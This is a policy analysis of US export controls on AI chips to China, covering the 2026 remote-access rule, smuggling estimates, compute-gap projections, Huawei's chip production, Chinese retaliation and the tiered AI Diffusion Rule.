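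Export controls depend on knowing who the customer is. An exporter breaks the law if it ships with "knowledge" of a forbidden use, which in export law includes being aware that such a use is highly probable, so a seller can't safely ignore warning signs. US officials can inspect a foreign data center, but sellers do much of the checking, and they lose the sale if they find a problem.

### The remote-access rule

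Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not buy an H100 could still lawfully rent one abroad. BIS concluded in 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, and reaffirmed this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) narrows that position by regulating the hardware behind the service. Its license requirement applies when the supplier knows that a data center will provide "significant" computing power to companies from China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. It also covers companies elsewhere whose ultimate parent is in one of those places, such as a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore.

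"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 TPP in aggregate. For the H100, that comes to:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

The limit, equivalent to about 760 H100s, is small by the standards of frontier AI. At the 30 percent efficiency that Sastry and colleagues assume, 760 H100s would need about 17 months to perform 10²⁵ operations and 14 years to perform 10²⁶. A customer below the limit could hardly train a leading model from scratch but could run one, since a copy of a large model may need only a few dozen chips. Because the limit is based on total processing performance (TPP) rather than the number of chips, a customer buying newer chips with twice the TPP of an H100 would reach it at about 380.

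The rule adds together the computing power of "linked data centers", which are sites that share resources, balance workloads and copy data across a network so that they work as a unified whole. Suppose an operator gives a Chinese customer 500 H100s in each of two buildings. Each building supplies 7.9 million TPP, which is below the limit, but together they supply 15.8 million. If the customer can use the buildings as one machine, it has the combined computing power of all 1,000 chips. Counting the buildings separately would also encourage operators to build many small sites instead of one large one. Morrison Foerster advises companies with several sites to check whether the definition covers them, and singles out the counting method as a topic for public comments, which BIS will accept until January 19, 2027.

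A data center's owner or operator also needs a license if the data center bought chips for local customers and later starts renting a significant amount to a Chinese company. Many export rules have a *de minimis* exception for foreign products with little American content, but this rule does not. Data centers that were already serving Chinese customers above the limit have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license or "face future export restrictions".

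BIS will consider license applications case by case, so Chinese companies may still be able to rent large clusters with permission. The rule also exempts commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people, because BIS considers them less of a threat. These systems can run on the same chips as a chatbot, so the legal status of a cluster depends on what it is computing. Sastry and colleagues conceded that an inspector who finds a data center still doesn't know what it is computing.

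Morrison Foerster also objects that BIS makes "significant but contestable assertions" about whether earlier rental arrangements were legal. Companies that relied on the 2009 and 2014 opinions have good reason to contest those assertions.

The market reacted before BIS had decided any of these questions. Nanos, Patel and Sherman's *No Red Flags* (2026), an article for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, cites reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop sending AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, all among the five that now need their own licenses. Dell and Supermicro reportedly told customers there that they could not deliver existing orders. Some data center operators with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their chips, and banks had suspended loans. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports that the firm has tracked $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed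 or cancelled since the rule appeared. That figure includes some temporary disruption, and it doesn't measure how much computing power Chinese companies have lost, because some may find it elsewhere.

### How many chips got through

SemiAnalysis estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China, measuring computing capacity by the electricity it draws. At about 1.25 kilowatts per H100, excluding cooling, that would be roughly 1.2 million H100s. The number of chips would be lower if many were newer models, which use more power, or if the estimate includes cooling.

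Most of the data behind the figure is private, but Nanos and colleagues show part of their reasoning with public trade statistics. China reports importing servers from Taiwan worth 75 times as much as those Taiwan reports sending to China. Taiwan records where it ships a server, while China records where the server was made, so a Taiwanese server that reaches China through a third country counts as trade between the two only in China's figures.

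A gap of this kind proves little by itself, because trade statistics never match perfectly and the customs category also includes ordinary servers, which China may buy freely. Nanos and colleagues acknowledge this and use prices to distinguish AI servers from ordinary ones. Shipments through Indonesia and Malaysia had an average value of $350,000 to $450,000 per server. Ordinary servers cost far less, and the average rose sharply in 2026, so many of the machines were probably AI servers. On this basis, Nanos and colleagues count at least $11 billion of such trade in 2026.

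The public evidence supports only part of the larger estimate. At $400,000 per server, $11 billion buys 27,500 servers. A typical AI server holds eight chips, so that is 220,000 chips, which would draw 275 megawatts at 1.25 kilowatts each. Even if they were new models drawing twice as much, the total would be 550 megawatts, a little over a third of the estimated 1.5 gigawatts. The rest must have arrived in other years or through trade that these figures miss, and outsiders have to rely on SemiAnalysis for that part. An average price also can't show which chips a particular server contains or whether anyone had a license for them. SemiAnalysis sells subscriptions to the data, so it has some incentive to publish a striking number, but also an incentive to be accurate.

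The statistics leave out rented chips. Before November, Chinese companies could lawfully use them, so it would be wrong to count them as smuggled, but they still added to those companies' computing power.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee under oath on December 3, 2026, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips" (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). He did not say how many. He had never before acknowledged that smuggling happens, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026).

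Much of the hearing concerned Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company that bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips and that US officials have investigated over its Chinese customers. Huang had briefly lost his job in November over news of his undisclosed relationship with a former Megaspeed executive. He testified that Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June 2025, after inspections in which "they did not want us to look at some of the boxes". Huang (2026) said in his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang*, that he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips to China, and that he believed Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought would divert them.

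Huang's testimony is good evidence that smuggling occurs, because he had every reason to deny it, but it is poor evidence of the scale. In a House interview two days earlier that lasted more than 11 hours, he said "I do not recall" 138 times and "I don't know" 122 times, according to the committees' count reported in PBS News' *Nvidia CEO Huang said he did not know or could not recall* (2026). Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who supports the controls, thinks the hearings' most important purpose was to find out how many chips reached China, and that they failed to do so. In *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, he wants investigators to go through the records of Nvidia and all its customers and count the chips sent to each data center in Southeast Asia and elsewhere.

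### The gap in computing power

How much leaked chips matter depends on how much other computing power Chinese companies can use. Rhodium Group compares the computing power installed in the United States with the total available to Chinese firms, and projects the ratio under a transactional policy and a strict one. Under the transactional policy, President Trump lets Chinese firms rent American chips through the large American cloud companies. Under the strict policy, the administration and Congress enforce controls on remote access and smuggling, and stop H200 sales to China.

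| Policy | US advantage in 2027 | In 2030, if Chinese chip production grows slowly | In 2030, if it grows fast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Transactional | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

Rhodium expects the United States to have 6 times as much computing power as China in 2027, or 12 times as much if the controls are strictly enforced. If the American total is the same in both cases, strict enforcement would halve the Chinese total. This implies that rented chips, smuggled chips and H200s would otherwise supply about half of the computing power available to Chinese firms that year. That is a large gap in the controls, and the United States could still take away much of China's computing power by closing it.

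In these scenarios for 2030, Chinese chip production matters about as much as American enforcement. The United States has five times as much computing power as China if it enforces controls strictly and Chinese production grows fast, and also if it takes a transactional approach and Chinese production grows slowly. The 2030 results depend largely on the assumptions about Chinese production.

Kumar and Manning projected that the world's AI compute would grow about 4.1-fold a year. At that pace, a sixfold advantage equals about 15 months of growth and a twelvefold advantage about 21 months. Strict enforcement, by raising the advantage from sixfold to twelvefold, would therefore put China roughly six more months behind in computing power in 2027. If compute only doubled each year, the same change would put China a full year further behind.

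### The gap between models

Chinese models are much closer to American ones than these figures suggest. The machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka used a set of benchmark scores in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 3, 2026) to estimate that the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026) found a longer lag in hacking and other cybersecurity skills, which matter more to the controls' stated purpose.

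Both figures cover only released models. American laboratories keep stronger ones to themselves, so the gap between the two countries' best models is probably larger. But compute isn't the only thing that matters. Raschka put the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, six months behind. It trailed a Chinese open model even though Amazon can buy chips without restriction and runs one of the world's largest cloud businesses.

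Distillation may be part of the explanation. The Next Web reported that three US security agencies issued an advisory on September 8, 2026, accusing six Chinese companies of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models. The six include DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, which develops Kimi. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using it to build competing products. Chinese officials reportedly defended it in July as a standard technique. In a Reuters report from November, an unnamed US official said Washington considers distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

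If the official is right, the small gap is weaker evidence against chip controls than it looks. Controls could be holding back everything that Chinese laboratories do without help from American models, and a company that learns mainly from a rival's answers may find it hard to overtake that rival. But the same explanation is a reason not to rely on chip controls to keep abilities out of China. If a laboratory can recover most of a model's abilities by learning from its answers, denying the laboratory chips delays those abilities by much less than the difference in computing power suggests.

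None of these measures shows what would have happened without controls. With free access to American chips, Chinese companies might have caught up or moved ahead, or they might be about where they are now. The three-month gap is consistent with all three outcomes.

### Having a good model and running it widely

Benchmark scores measure what one copy of a model can do, not how many copies a country has enough chips to run. Suppose two countries have equally good models and each copy needs 30 chips. A country with 1.2 million chips can run 40,000 copies, while one with 100,000 chips can run about 3,300. Their benchmark scores would be the same, but the first country could put AI agents to work in twelve times as many offices, laboratories and military units.

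Having fewer chips can also lower the quality of a model's answers. By Ord's rough rule, using twelve times as much inference compute on each question helps nearly as much as a sixfold increase in training compute. A country with few chips also has to choose between serving customers, training the next model and testing new ideas, and benchmarks don't record that tradeoff.

This supports the defenders who say the aim is to deny China an AI ecosystem, meaning the chips, cloud services and customers that turn a model into something people use every day. BIS describes a similar purpose for its November rule, which is meant to stop Chinese companies from training or running advanced models on American chips. BIS lists cyber-espionage and weapons development among the uses it fears.

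One limit of this argument is that some of the feared uses need little computing power. One team of hackers could do serious damage with a few copies of a good model, so a control that limits mass use may not limit the most dangerous use. Another limit is that a company in Brazil or India can download an open-weight Chinese model and run it on its own chips, so a shortage of chips in China does little to keep such models from spreading abroad. SemiAnalysis expects Chinese laboratories to respond to the November rule by training at home and running their models overseas, according to AIAIAI.FYI, though the rule also limits their ability to run models overseas.

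Model rankings can't show whether Chinese users are actually going without AI. Better evidence would be prices, usage caps and waiting times at Chinese AI services, and figures on how Chinese laboratories divide their chips between research and customers.

### Is the policy at fault, or its enforcement?

McGuire and other defenders blame the leaks more on poor enforcement than on the controls. Megaspeed's history offers evidence for this view. When it became a certified Nvidia cloud provider in November 2023, it had no customers and no experience running a data center. It ended that year with $5.7 million in cash, then obtained billions of dollars in financing. McGuire thinks these facts raise serious questions about whether Nvidia ignored warning signs. Megaspeed reportedly kept receiving chips from other companies after Nvidia stopped selling to it.

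The government was also slow to act. Rhodium cites reports that the Commerce Department paused its Megaspeed investigation after Nvidia's general counsel contacted the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), and that it delayed adding the company to the Entity List for months, although Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and others wanted it to act. It listed Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian organizations on November 23, after the scandal broke. The Treasury and the National Security Council, rather than BIS, wrote the remote-access rule, according to BIS's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Senator Elizabeth Warren wanted to know why Huang had put profits ahead of national security and "why our government let him do that" (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026).

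Suppliers halted shipments quickly in November, which suggests that firmer rules do change behavior. Still, weak enforcement is partly a result of how the policy works. Chip controls leave much of the checking to companies that earn money from each sale, and they leave licensing to officials who also want good trade relations and healthy American exporters. Those conditions have lasted through two administrations. A fair comparison with other policies has to assume the controls that governments are likely to enforce, not perfect enforcement. Huang now says that "no company alone can stop smuggling", which is probably true, although the claim also serves Nvidia's interests.

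Even perfect enforcement would delay China only for a limited time, and supporters and opponents of the controls disagree about how much that delay matters. Rhodium traces the disagreement to recursive self-improvement. In its full form, which does not yet exist, models would design their successors without human help. Anthropic and many other supporters of strict controls think this may be only months away and could give the leader a decisive advantage. If so, a six-month delay at the right moment could matter enormously, and loosening controls now would be a grave mistake. Huang and others see self-improvement as another step in ordinary AI development. If they are right, China could catch up after the delay, having learned in the meantime to do without American suppliers.

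Huang would instead have the world build its AI infrastructure on American technology, with American customers getting the best chips first and in the largest numbers. Chinese companies would stay dependent on Nvidia, and Washington could use that dependence later. This argument again relies on Hirschman's influence effect, and it has the weakness that Liu and Yang identified. Rhodium observes that Beijing is already giving up some American chips to encourage its own industry. Because China is working to end its dependence, that dependence may not give Washington much leverage.

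In *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in September 2026, Wessner (2026) accepts that semiconductor controls can delay China but argues that they cannot secure lasting American leadership and have costs of their own. He would keep targeted restrictions and combine them with sustained investment in American innovation. Few defenders of the controls would object to the investment. They differ from Wessner mainly in how much they expect the controls to achieve. In his view, a delay is worthwhile only if the United States uses it to move ahead, so the policy's success depends heavily on spending that export law does not provide.

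Rhodium finds that even the transactional policy requires an end to smuggling and unregulated rental, because the United States can't sell access on its own terms if Chinese companies can get the same chips without accepting those terms. Rhodium thinks fear of Chinese retaliation and shifting influence among the president's advisers will probably produce a mixture of the two policies. Beijing would keep building its own industry, while Washington would bear some of the drawbacks of strict controls without getting all of the delay.

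Congress may narrow the president's choices. As of December 5, 2026, two bills that would extend the controls had not become law. The Remote Access Security Act (RASA) would add control over remote access to the export-control statute, giving rules like November's a firmer legal basis than BIS's reinterpretation of its older powers. The MATCH Act would tighten controls on chipmaking equipment and ban exports to China of all ASML's immersion lithography machines, an older type than the extreme ultraviolet machines that China already cannot buy. Nanos and colleagues described both bills on December 4 as on the way. McGuire expected Congress to pass three export-control measures by the end of the year, including MATCH and the AI Overwatch Act, which would bar sales of Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months. MATCH would most directly affect Rhodium's 2030 figures,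 because the machines it covers are among those China needs to make its own chips.

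## How China adapted and retaliated

Rhodium's forecasts for 2030 depend largely on how many AI chips China makes for itself, and some critics think American export controls are increasing that number. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, suggest that the controls may have forced China "to build a cheaper, open, self-sufficient stack and then give it away".

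According to the backfire argument, export controls could speed up China's progress instead of slowing it. On this view, Chinese companies that can't buy Nvidia's chips buy Chinese ones, and the chipmakers spend the revenue on better designs. Meanwhile, laboratories that are short of computing power learn to use it more efficiently. They release their models' weights, and developers elsewhere improve the models and spread them. The claim about chips could be right even if the claim about models is wrong, and vice versa.

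### Who protected the market for Chinese chips

AI chip sales in China have shifted from Nvidia toward Huawei. Park's *The Great Decoupling* reports that Nvidia had 39 percent of the Chinese market in 2024, and that the research firm Bernstein projected 8 percent for 2026, with about half the market going to Huawei. Huawei, which designs China's leading line of AI chips, the Ascend, expected its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to about $12 billion in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*.

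Beijing also restricted Nvidia's sales in China. After President Trump approved H200 sales in December 2025, Chinese companies reportedly ordered about two million of the chips, but Chinese customs blocked them in January. Two weeks later, Beijing conditionally allowed ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent to buy more than 400,000 in total. The Next Web's *US clears H200 sales to 10 Chinese firms* reports that American licenses in May let about ten companies buy up to 75,000 each, but that no chips had arrived because Beijing had told companies to pause their orders while it reviewed their dependence on American chips. ByteDance and Tencent eventually received about 10,000 each. Beijing told companies to keep the chips outside mainland China, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia's H200 finally reaches Chinese buyers, though maybe not mainland China*.

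In November, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, announced that the company had stopped shipping these chips to China but did not explain why. In the previous quarter, it had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation there. Reuters had reported that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing would not approve large imports, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). These figures are hard to reconcile, because if the quarter's revenue had paid for all 600,000 chips, each would have cost $4,000, about a tenth of the price of Nvidia's newer B300. Either most of the stock was not in that quarter's sales or the count is too high.

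Beijing rejected the H200, although it was better than any chip Chinese companies could supply. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, said Chinese leaders wanted to keep investment "focused on their own domestic industry". Every H200 sold would take an order from Huawei while it was still learning to compete. Beijing also wanted a secure supply. Washington had restricted the weaker H20 in April 2025, and Beijing responded by pressing companies to switch to Chinese chips, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026). Eric Xu, who heads Huawei, conceded that Chinese chips were slower than imported ones but said their supply was guaranteed.

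Beijing also sacrificed less than it appears. Engineers on the mainland can use chips in Hong Kong over a network, so Beijing could protect the domestic hardware market while a few large companies still got some use out of the H200.

Graylin and Rosenwasser infer from the refusal that China is not in an all-out race to artificial general intelligence, because a country in such a race would take the better chip. But a government that expected a long contest might also refuse it, giving up some computing power now to have a secure supply later.

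American restrictions helped create protected demand for Chinese chipmakers. But the two million orders show that many customers would have gone back to Nvidia as soon as they could if Beijing had not intervened.

### What the revenue can buy

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, nearly double the 800,000 it made in 2025. Nvidia will make about 5.9 million chips. Measured by arithmetic speed, Huawei's output would be equivalent to 880,000 Nvidia H100s and Nvidia's to 23 million, so Huawei would produce less than 4 percent as much computing power. At the end of the estimate's error range most favorable to Huawei, that figure would be only 6 percent.

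Memory is the main limit on Huawei's production. Leading AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data quickly. Two South Korean companies and one American company dominate the market. Epoch AI estimates where Huawei gets the memory for its 2026 chips:

| Chip | Units | Memory |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | A slower type, probably Chinese |
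| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled in 2025 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

About a third of the chips therefore depend on foreign HBM. Chinese companies accumulated about 13 million stacks in late 2024, before American controls on HBM took effect, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. If Huawei had to rely on Chinese HBM alone, its output in 2028 would be equivalent to about one million H100s, roughly 1 percent of Nvidia's. Epoch AI acknowledges that the smuggling figure is speculative, and the figure for Chinese HBM may be too high. Downing (2026), in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*, reported in late November that no Chinese manufacturer was yet making HBM in volume and that Huawei had not named the source of its HBM.

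Because high-bandwidth memory is scarce, Chinese chipmakers increasingly buy it on the grey market, typically for several times what foreign buyers pay, according to Reuters' *China's AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites* (2026). Some of the money Huawei earns from protected demand therefore goes to middlemen instead of engineers. In September, Huawei was quoting more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000) for the 950DT, 20 to 50 percent more than two months earlier.

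That price makes the 950DT worse value relative to Nvidia's B300 than Epoch AI estimated. Epoch AI assumed that a 950DT would cost about $20,000, and calculated that the B300 does 3.4 times as much 4-bit arithmetic per dollar. With the 950DT at $37,000, the B300 does more than six times as much. Epoch AI's assumed price also made the two chips equal in memory bandwidth per dollar, which matters more than arithmetic for some inference work. At the higher 950DT price, the B300 provides nearly twice as much bandwidth per dollar.

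SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, can probably make enough processors for Huawei, but it can't fit as much computation on each one as TSMC can. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* put SMIC's advanced capacity at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 and forecast 80,000 in 2027. But SMIC has no access to extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, and its best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimeter, compared with 224 million for the TSMC process for Nvidia's next generation.

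Huawei plans to double its chips' performance in each of the next two generations. SMIC's next process increases transistor density by only about 20 percent, so most of the gain must come from larger chips or from putting more of them in one package. Both increase the risk that a defect ruins an expensive product. Huawei also hopes to stack layers of circuits, but not in its AI chips until 2030. On paper, Nvidia's best chip is nearly 7 times as fast as Huawei's Ascend 950, and Epoch AI expects the gap to reach about 17.5 times in 2027.

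Huawei has adapted by connecting more chips. Its next system links 8,192 chips, compared with 72 in Nvidia's fastest network. Data traveling between distant chips in Huawei's system must cross shared connections that may be congested, so performance will depend heavily on the software that divides up the work.

Protected demand probably helps most with software. Nvidia's CUDA programming tools improved partly because leading AI companies kept finding their faults, and Chinese laboratories that have to use Huawei's Ascend chips can do the same for Huawei. DeepSeek once tried to train a model on Ascend chips and could not complete a run, even with Huawei's engineers on site. Tao (2026) reports in *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*, an article for the state-owned Global Times, that by November 2026 an open-source project listed support for running DeepSeek's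 V4-Pro on several Ascend systems. But running a model is easier than training one. Epoch AI still puts Huawei's software years behind CUDA, and Chinese laboratories choose Nvidia when they can.

Revenue does pay for improvement, but so far it has not closed the gap with Nvidia. In Epoch AI's optimistic scenario for 2030, which assumes a huge expansion of Chinese memory production, Huawei makes the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s a year. That would be 14 to 20 times its 2026 output but less than a fifth of what Nvidia may produce in 2028.

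### Scarcity and efficiency

DeepSeek trained its V3 and R1 models on H800s, slower chips that Nvidia designed to comply with earlier American limits. The models' success popularized the idea that scarcity leads to efficiency.

Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, looked for the same effect across AI research. They searched titles and abstracts for work on saving computation, such as compressing models, speeding up inference or running AI on small devices. For each topic and quarter they calculated:

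(Chinese papers − American papers) − (the same difference in the third quarter of 2022)

Jin and colleagues found that, since just before the October 2022 controls, China's paper count has risen by a larger number than America's in several topics, including compression and more efficient fine-tuning.

The formula compares numbers of papers rather than shares of all papers, which weakens the result. Suppose Chinese papers rise from 100 to 200 in every field of AI while American papers rise from 100 to 150. The formula then gives 50 for research on efficiency and 50 for everything else, even though no one has changed topics. China's total AI output did grow quickly in these years, as Jin and colleagues show. To detect a shift toward efficiency, they would need to compare efficiency topics with topics unrelated to chip scarcity.

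A shortage of chips is still a plausible reason for Chinese engineers to work on efficiency. But they publish many of their methods, and an American company with twenty times as many chips can use them too. Greater efficiency eases the shortage but doesn't necessarily give China an advantage.

### Whether the controls encouraged open models

The main experiment by Jin and colleagues used data from GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. Programmers can "fork" someone else's project, which makes a personal copy they can modify. Jin and colleagues counted weekly forks around four American policy events: the CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022, and the export controls of October 2022, October 2023 and December 2024. They compared projects related to large language models with other projects, and compared activity they associated with China to activity they associated with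 the United States.

Weekly forks, or copies, of language-model projects rose by 0.143 per project in the Chinese group, about one extra copy a week for every seven projects. They rose by 0.012 in the American group, a difference of 0.131. The difference was largest around the export controls that directly limited advanced computing.

Jin and colleagues acknowledge that this is an association, and the design can't show that the controls caused it. Comparing language-model projects with others accounts for anything that affected all of GitHub at once, such as a holiday, but not for events specific to language models. For example, DeepSeek released V3 on December 26, 2024, less than four weeks after the last of the four policy events, and a popular new model gives programmers a reason to copy code regardless of US policy. Four events are also too few to average out such coincidences, and one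 of them, the CHIPS Act, was mainly a subsidy for American chipmaking.

The country labels are also rough, because Jin and colleagues did not know where the programmers were and inferred their country from the time of day. They assigned forks made from hour 0 through hour 17 to China and the rest to the United States. GitHub records times in UTC, and those eighteen hours include the whole working day in India and Europe and the morning in New York. The Chinese group also covers three times as many hours as the American group, so its increase was about twelve times as large in total but about four times as large per hour.

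Even if measured perfectly, the increase would show only that Chinese programmers turned to open models. The backfire argument also depends on outsiders taking part, and other evidence bears on that more directly. American and Chinese researchers mention Chinese open models in their papers at broadly similar rates. Researchers at American companies also mention them, though they somewhat prefer American models. A mention could mean that a researcher built on a model or only compared something with it. Outside developers have also improved open models. Among nearly 2,000 American and Chinese models on a public leaderboard, the best modified versions often matched or beat the official releases, especially among small models.

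US patents often name Llama, ChatGPT and Claude but hardly ever Qwen, Alibaba's family of models, or DeepSeek. Jin and colleagues think that lawyers and worries about regulation discourage companies from naming Chinese models, so patents understate their use. The simpler explanation is that American companies use them less in products than in research. Patent records can't show which explanation is right, because Chinese models would rarely be named in either case.

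Graylin and Rosenwasser report that Chinese open-weight models handled less than 2 percent of traffic on the routing service OpenRouter in late 2024 and about 61 percent of the traffic among its top models in 2026.

That is a real change in what OpenRouter's customers choose, but they are not typical users. The figures leave out people who use a company's own app and businesses that buy directly from a developer or a cloud provider. They also leave out organizations that run open models on their own machines, which would understate the Chinese share. Because the figures count tokens rather than people or money, a developer who sends millions of routine requests to a cheap model and a few difficult ones to an expensive model adds mostly to the cheap model's share. A request to a Chinese open model may also earn its creator nothing, because any company with enough chips can host the model.

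### Retaliation with materials and technology

China has also used its own chokepoints. In 2024, it banned sales of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States the day after Washington tightened its controls on chipmaking equipment and memory.

Rare earths have given China more leverage. China refines most of these metals, which go into the strong magnets in electric motors, missiles and precision machinery. In April 2025 it began requiring export licenses for seven of them, though that was a response to President Trump's tariffs, not to chip controls. It went much further in October 2025, ten days after BIS extended its Entity List restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones. The new Chinese rules would have required licenses even for some foreign-made goods containing small amounts of Chinese rare earths, with special scrutiny of uses in advanced chips. China was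 claiming authority over foreign products much as the United States does with its foreign direct product rule.

After Trump and President Xi Jinping met that month, both governments suspended their new rules, initially for a year. Trump approved the H200 sales some weeks later. China's rare earth controls may have contributed to that decision, but Nvidia's chief executive had also lobbied for it for months. The suspension of the BIS ownership rule is better evidence that retaliation worked, because each side suspended a specific restriction at the same time. However, restricting rare earths, like restricting chips, gives customers a reason to find other suppliers.

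On October 16, 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. The draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not using them through websites, apps or programming interfaces, AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. It would exempt technology that is already public and simplify licensing for open-source exports. The commerce ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. Until a final list takes effect, exporters of the listed technologies must register in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI*.

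Beijing might require licenses for new models, which complicates the claim that American controls have produced an open Chinese ecosystem. Companies can't recall weights they have already published, but Beijing could license later models freely or hold back the most capable ones once they become valuable enough. A foreign company that chose Chinese models to avoid depending on Washington would then depend on Beijing for upgrades.

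### What China would have done anyway

The strongest reply to the backfire argument is that China was trying to become self-reliant long before October 2022. Jin and colleagues cite national plans from 2016 and 2021 that made technological self-reliance a priority, and a 2015 policy that encouraged open innovation. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* adds that Chinese chip production began years before the AI boom. The 2021 plan is weaker evidence than the earlier documents because Washington had put Huawei on the Entity List in 2019, and Beijing was already reacting to American pressure.

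If China would have built its own chips anyway, its progress since 2022 doesn't show that the controls backfired. That progress should be compared with how fast China would have advanced if it could have bought all the American chips it wanted.

Free access to American chips would almost certainly have given China more computing power by now. The H200 computes as fast as the H100, so the two million H200s that Chinese companies reportedly ordered would have added the equivalent of two million H100s. Huawei's total output for 2026 is equivalent to 880,000 H100s. Even if every Huawei chip existed only because of American controls, that one set of orders would have supplied more than twice as much computing power. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* defends the controls with a similar calculation that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028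 or 2029.

So the case that export controls backfire in chips has to rest on the 2030s, when China may have a supply that Washington can't interrupt. The case in models is stronger today but harder to test, because companies also have commercial reasons to release weights. Newcomers can win users from established rivals by releasing weights, with or without a chip shortage.

Chipmaking tools that the United States does not restrict can help test whether the controls or the older policy drives substitution. If the controls do, Chinese companies should work hardest on replacing tools they can't buy. If the older policy does, they should also replace tools they can still buy freely, such as the machines that bond stacked chips together. Epoch AI reports that China's share of one Dutch supplier's sales rose from about 27 percent in the first half of 2025 to 45 percent by the last quarter, yet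 the Chinese company Naura introduced a competing machine in March 2026. That seems to fit the older policy better, although Naura's customers may expect Washington to restrict these machines next.

Budgets and production targets that Huawei, SMIC and China's memory makers set before October 2022 would be more informative, because they would show how much of today's expansion the companies had already planned. Another test could be whether Huawei's orders held up if Beijing let companies freely import the chips in Hong Kong. If they did, Huawei would be winning customers on price, performance or security of supply, but if they collapsed, it would still need protection.

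## How export rules rank countries and create dependence

Rules that keep American chips from China also affect buyers in countries on good terms with the United States, because a company in Malaysia, for example, can resell or rent its chips to Chinese customers. The US government therefore has to decide which countries and companies it trusts. It has done this in two quite different ways since January 2025. Critics say both leave much of the world dependent on American companies for AI.

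### Three tiers and a quota

The AI Diffusion Rule divided the world into three tiers. The top tier contained the United States and 18 allies, including Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom. The bottom tier contained China, Russia and other countries under a US arms embargo, plus Macau. The middle tier contained more than a hundred others, including Malaysia, Brazil and India, but also Poland, Portugal, Switzerland and Israel.

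BIS wanted to keep advanced AI from malicious actors while giving buyers who accepted security conditions access to the best American models and large clusters of chips, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. A worldwide rule would also make it harder for China to get chips through third countries.

Each middle-tier country had a quota of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, equivalent to about 50,000 H100s. A Malaysian company's order for 20,000 H100s, or 316 million TPP, would have used 40 percent of Malaysia's quota. BIS would have presumed that it should approve such orders until the quota ran out, and would then have refused them. If Malaysia had been in the top tier, the company could have bought the chips without an individual license or a quota. If Malaysia had been in the bottom tier, BIS would have presumed that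 it should refuse the order.

The quota was less strict than it sounds, because a buyer in the middle tier could also import about 1,700 H100s a year that needed no license and did not count toward it. At the 30 percent efficiency that Sastry and colleagues assume, 1,700 H100s would take about seven and a half months to perform 10²⁵ operations, the EU's threshold. The full quota of 50,000 would take about 11 weeks to perform 10²⁶.

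Data-center operators could also avoid the quota by becoming validated end users, companies that BIS vets in advance. A company based in the top tier could apply for universal status, which let it build almost anywhere outside the bottom tier. It had to keep at least 75 percent of its AI computing power in top-tier countries and could put no more than 7 percent in any one middle-tier country. American companies also had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States. The Malaysian company could apply only for national status, which covered one country at a time and allowed up to about 320,000 H100s there by the end of 2027. Both kinds of operator had to meet security standards, though the law firm Hogan Lovells notes that some baseline obligations would have taken effect only in January 2026.

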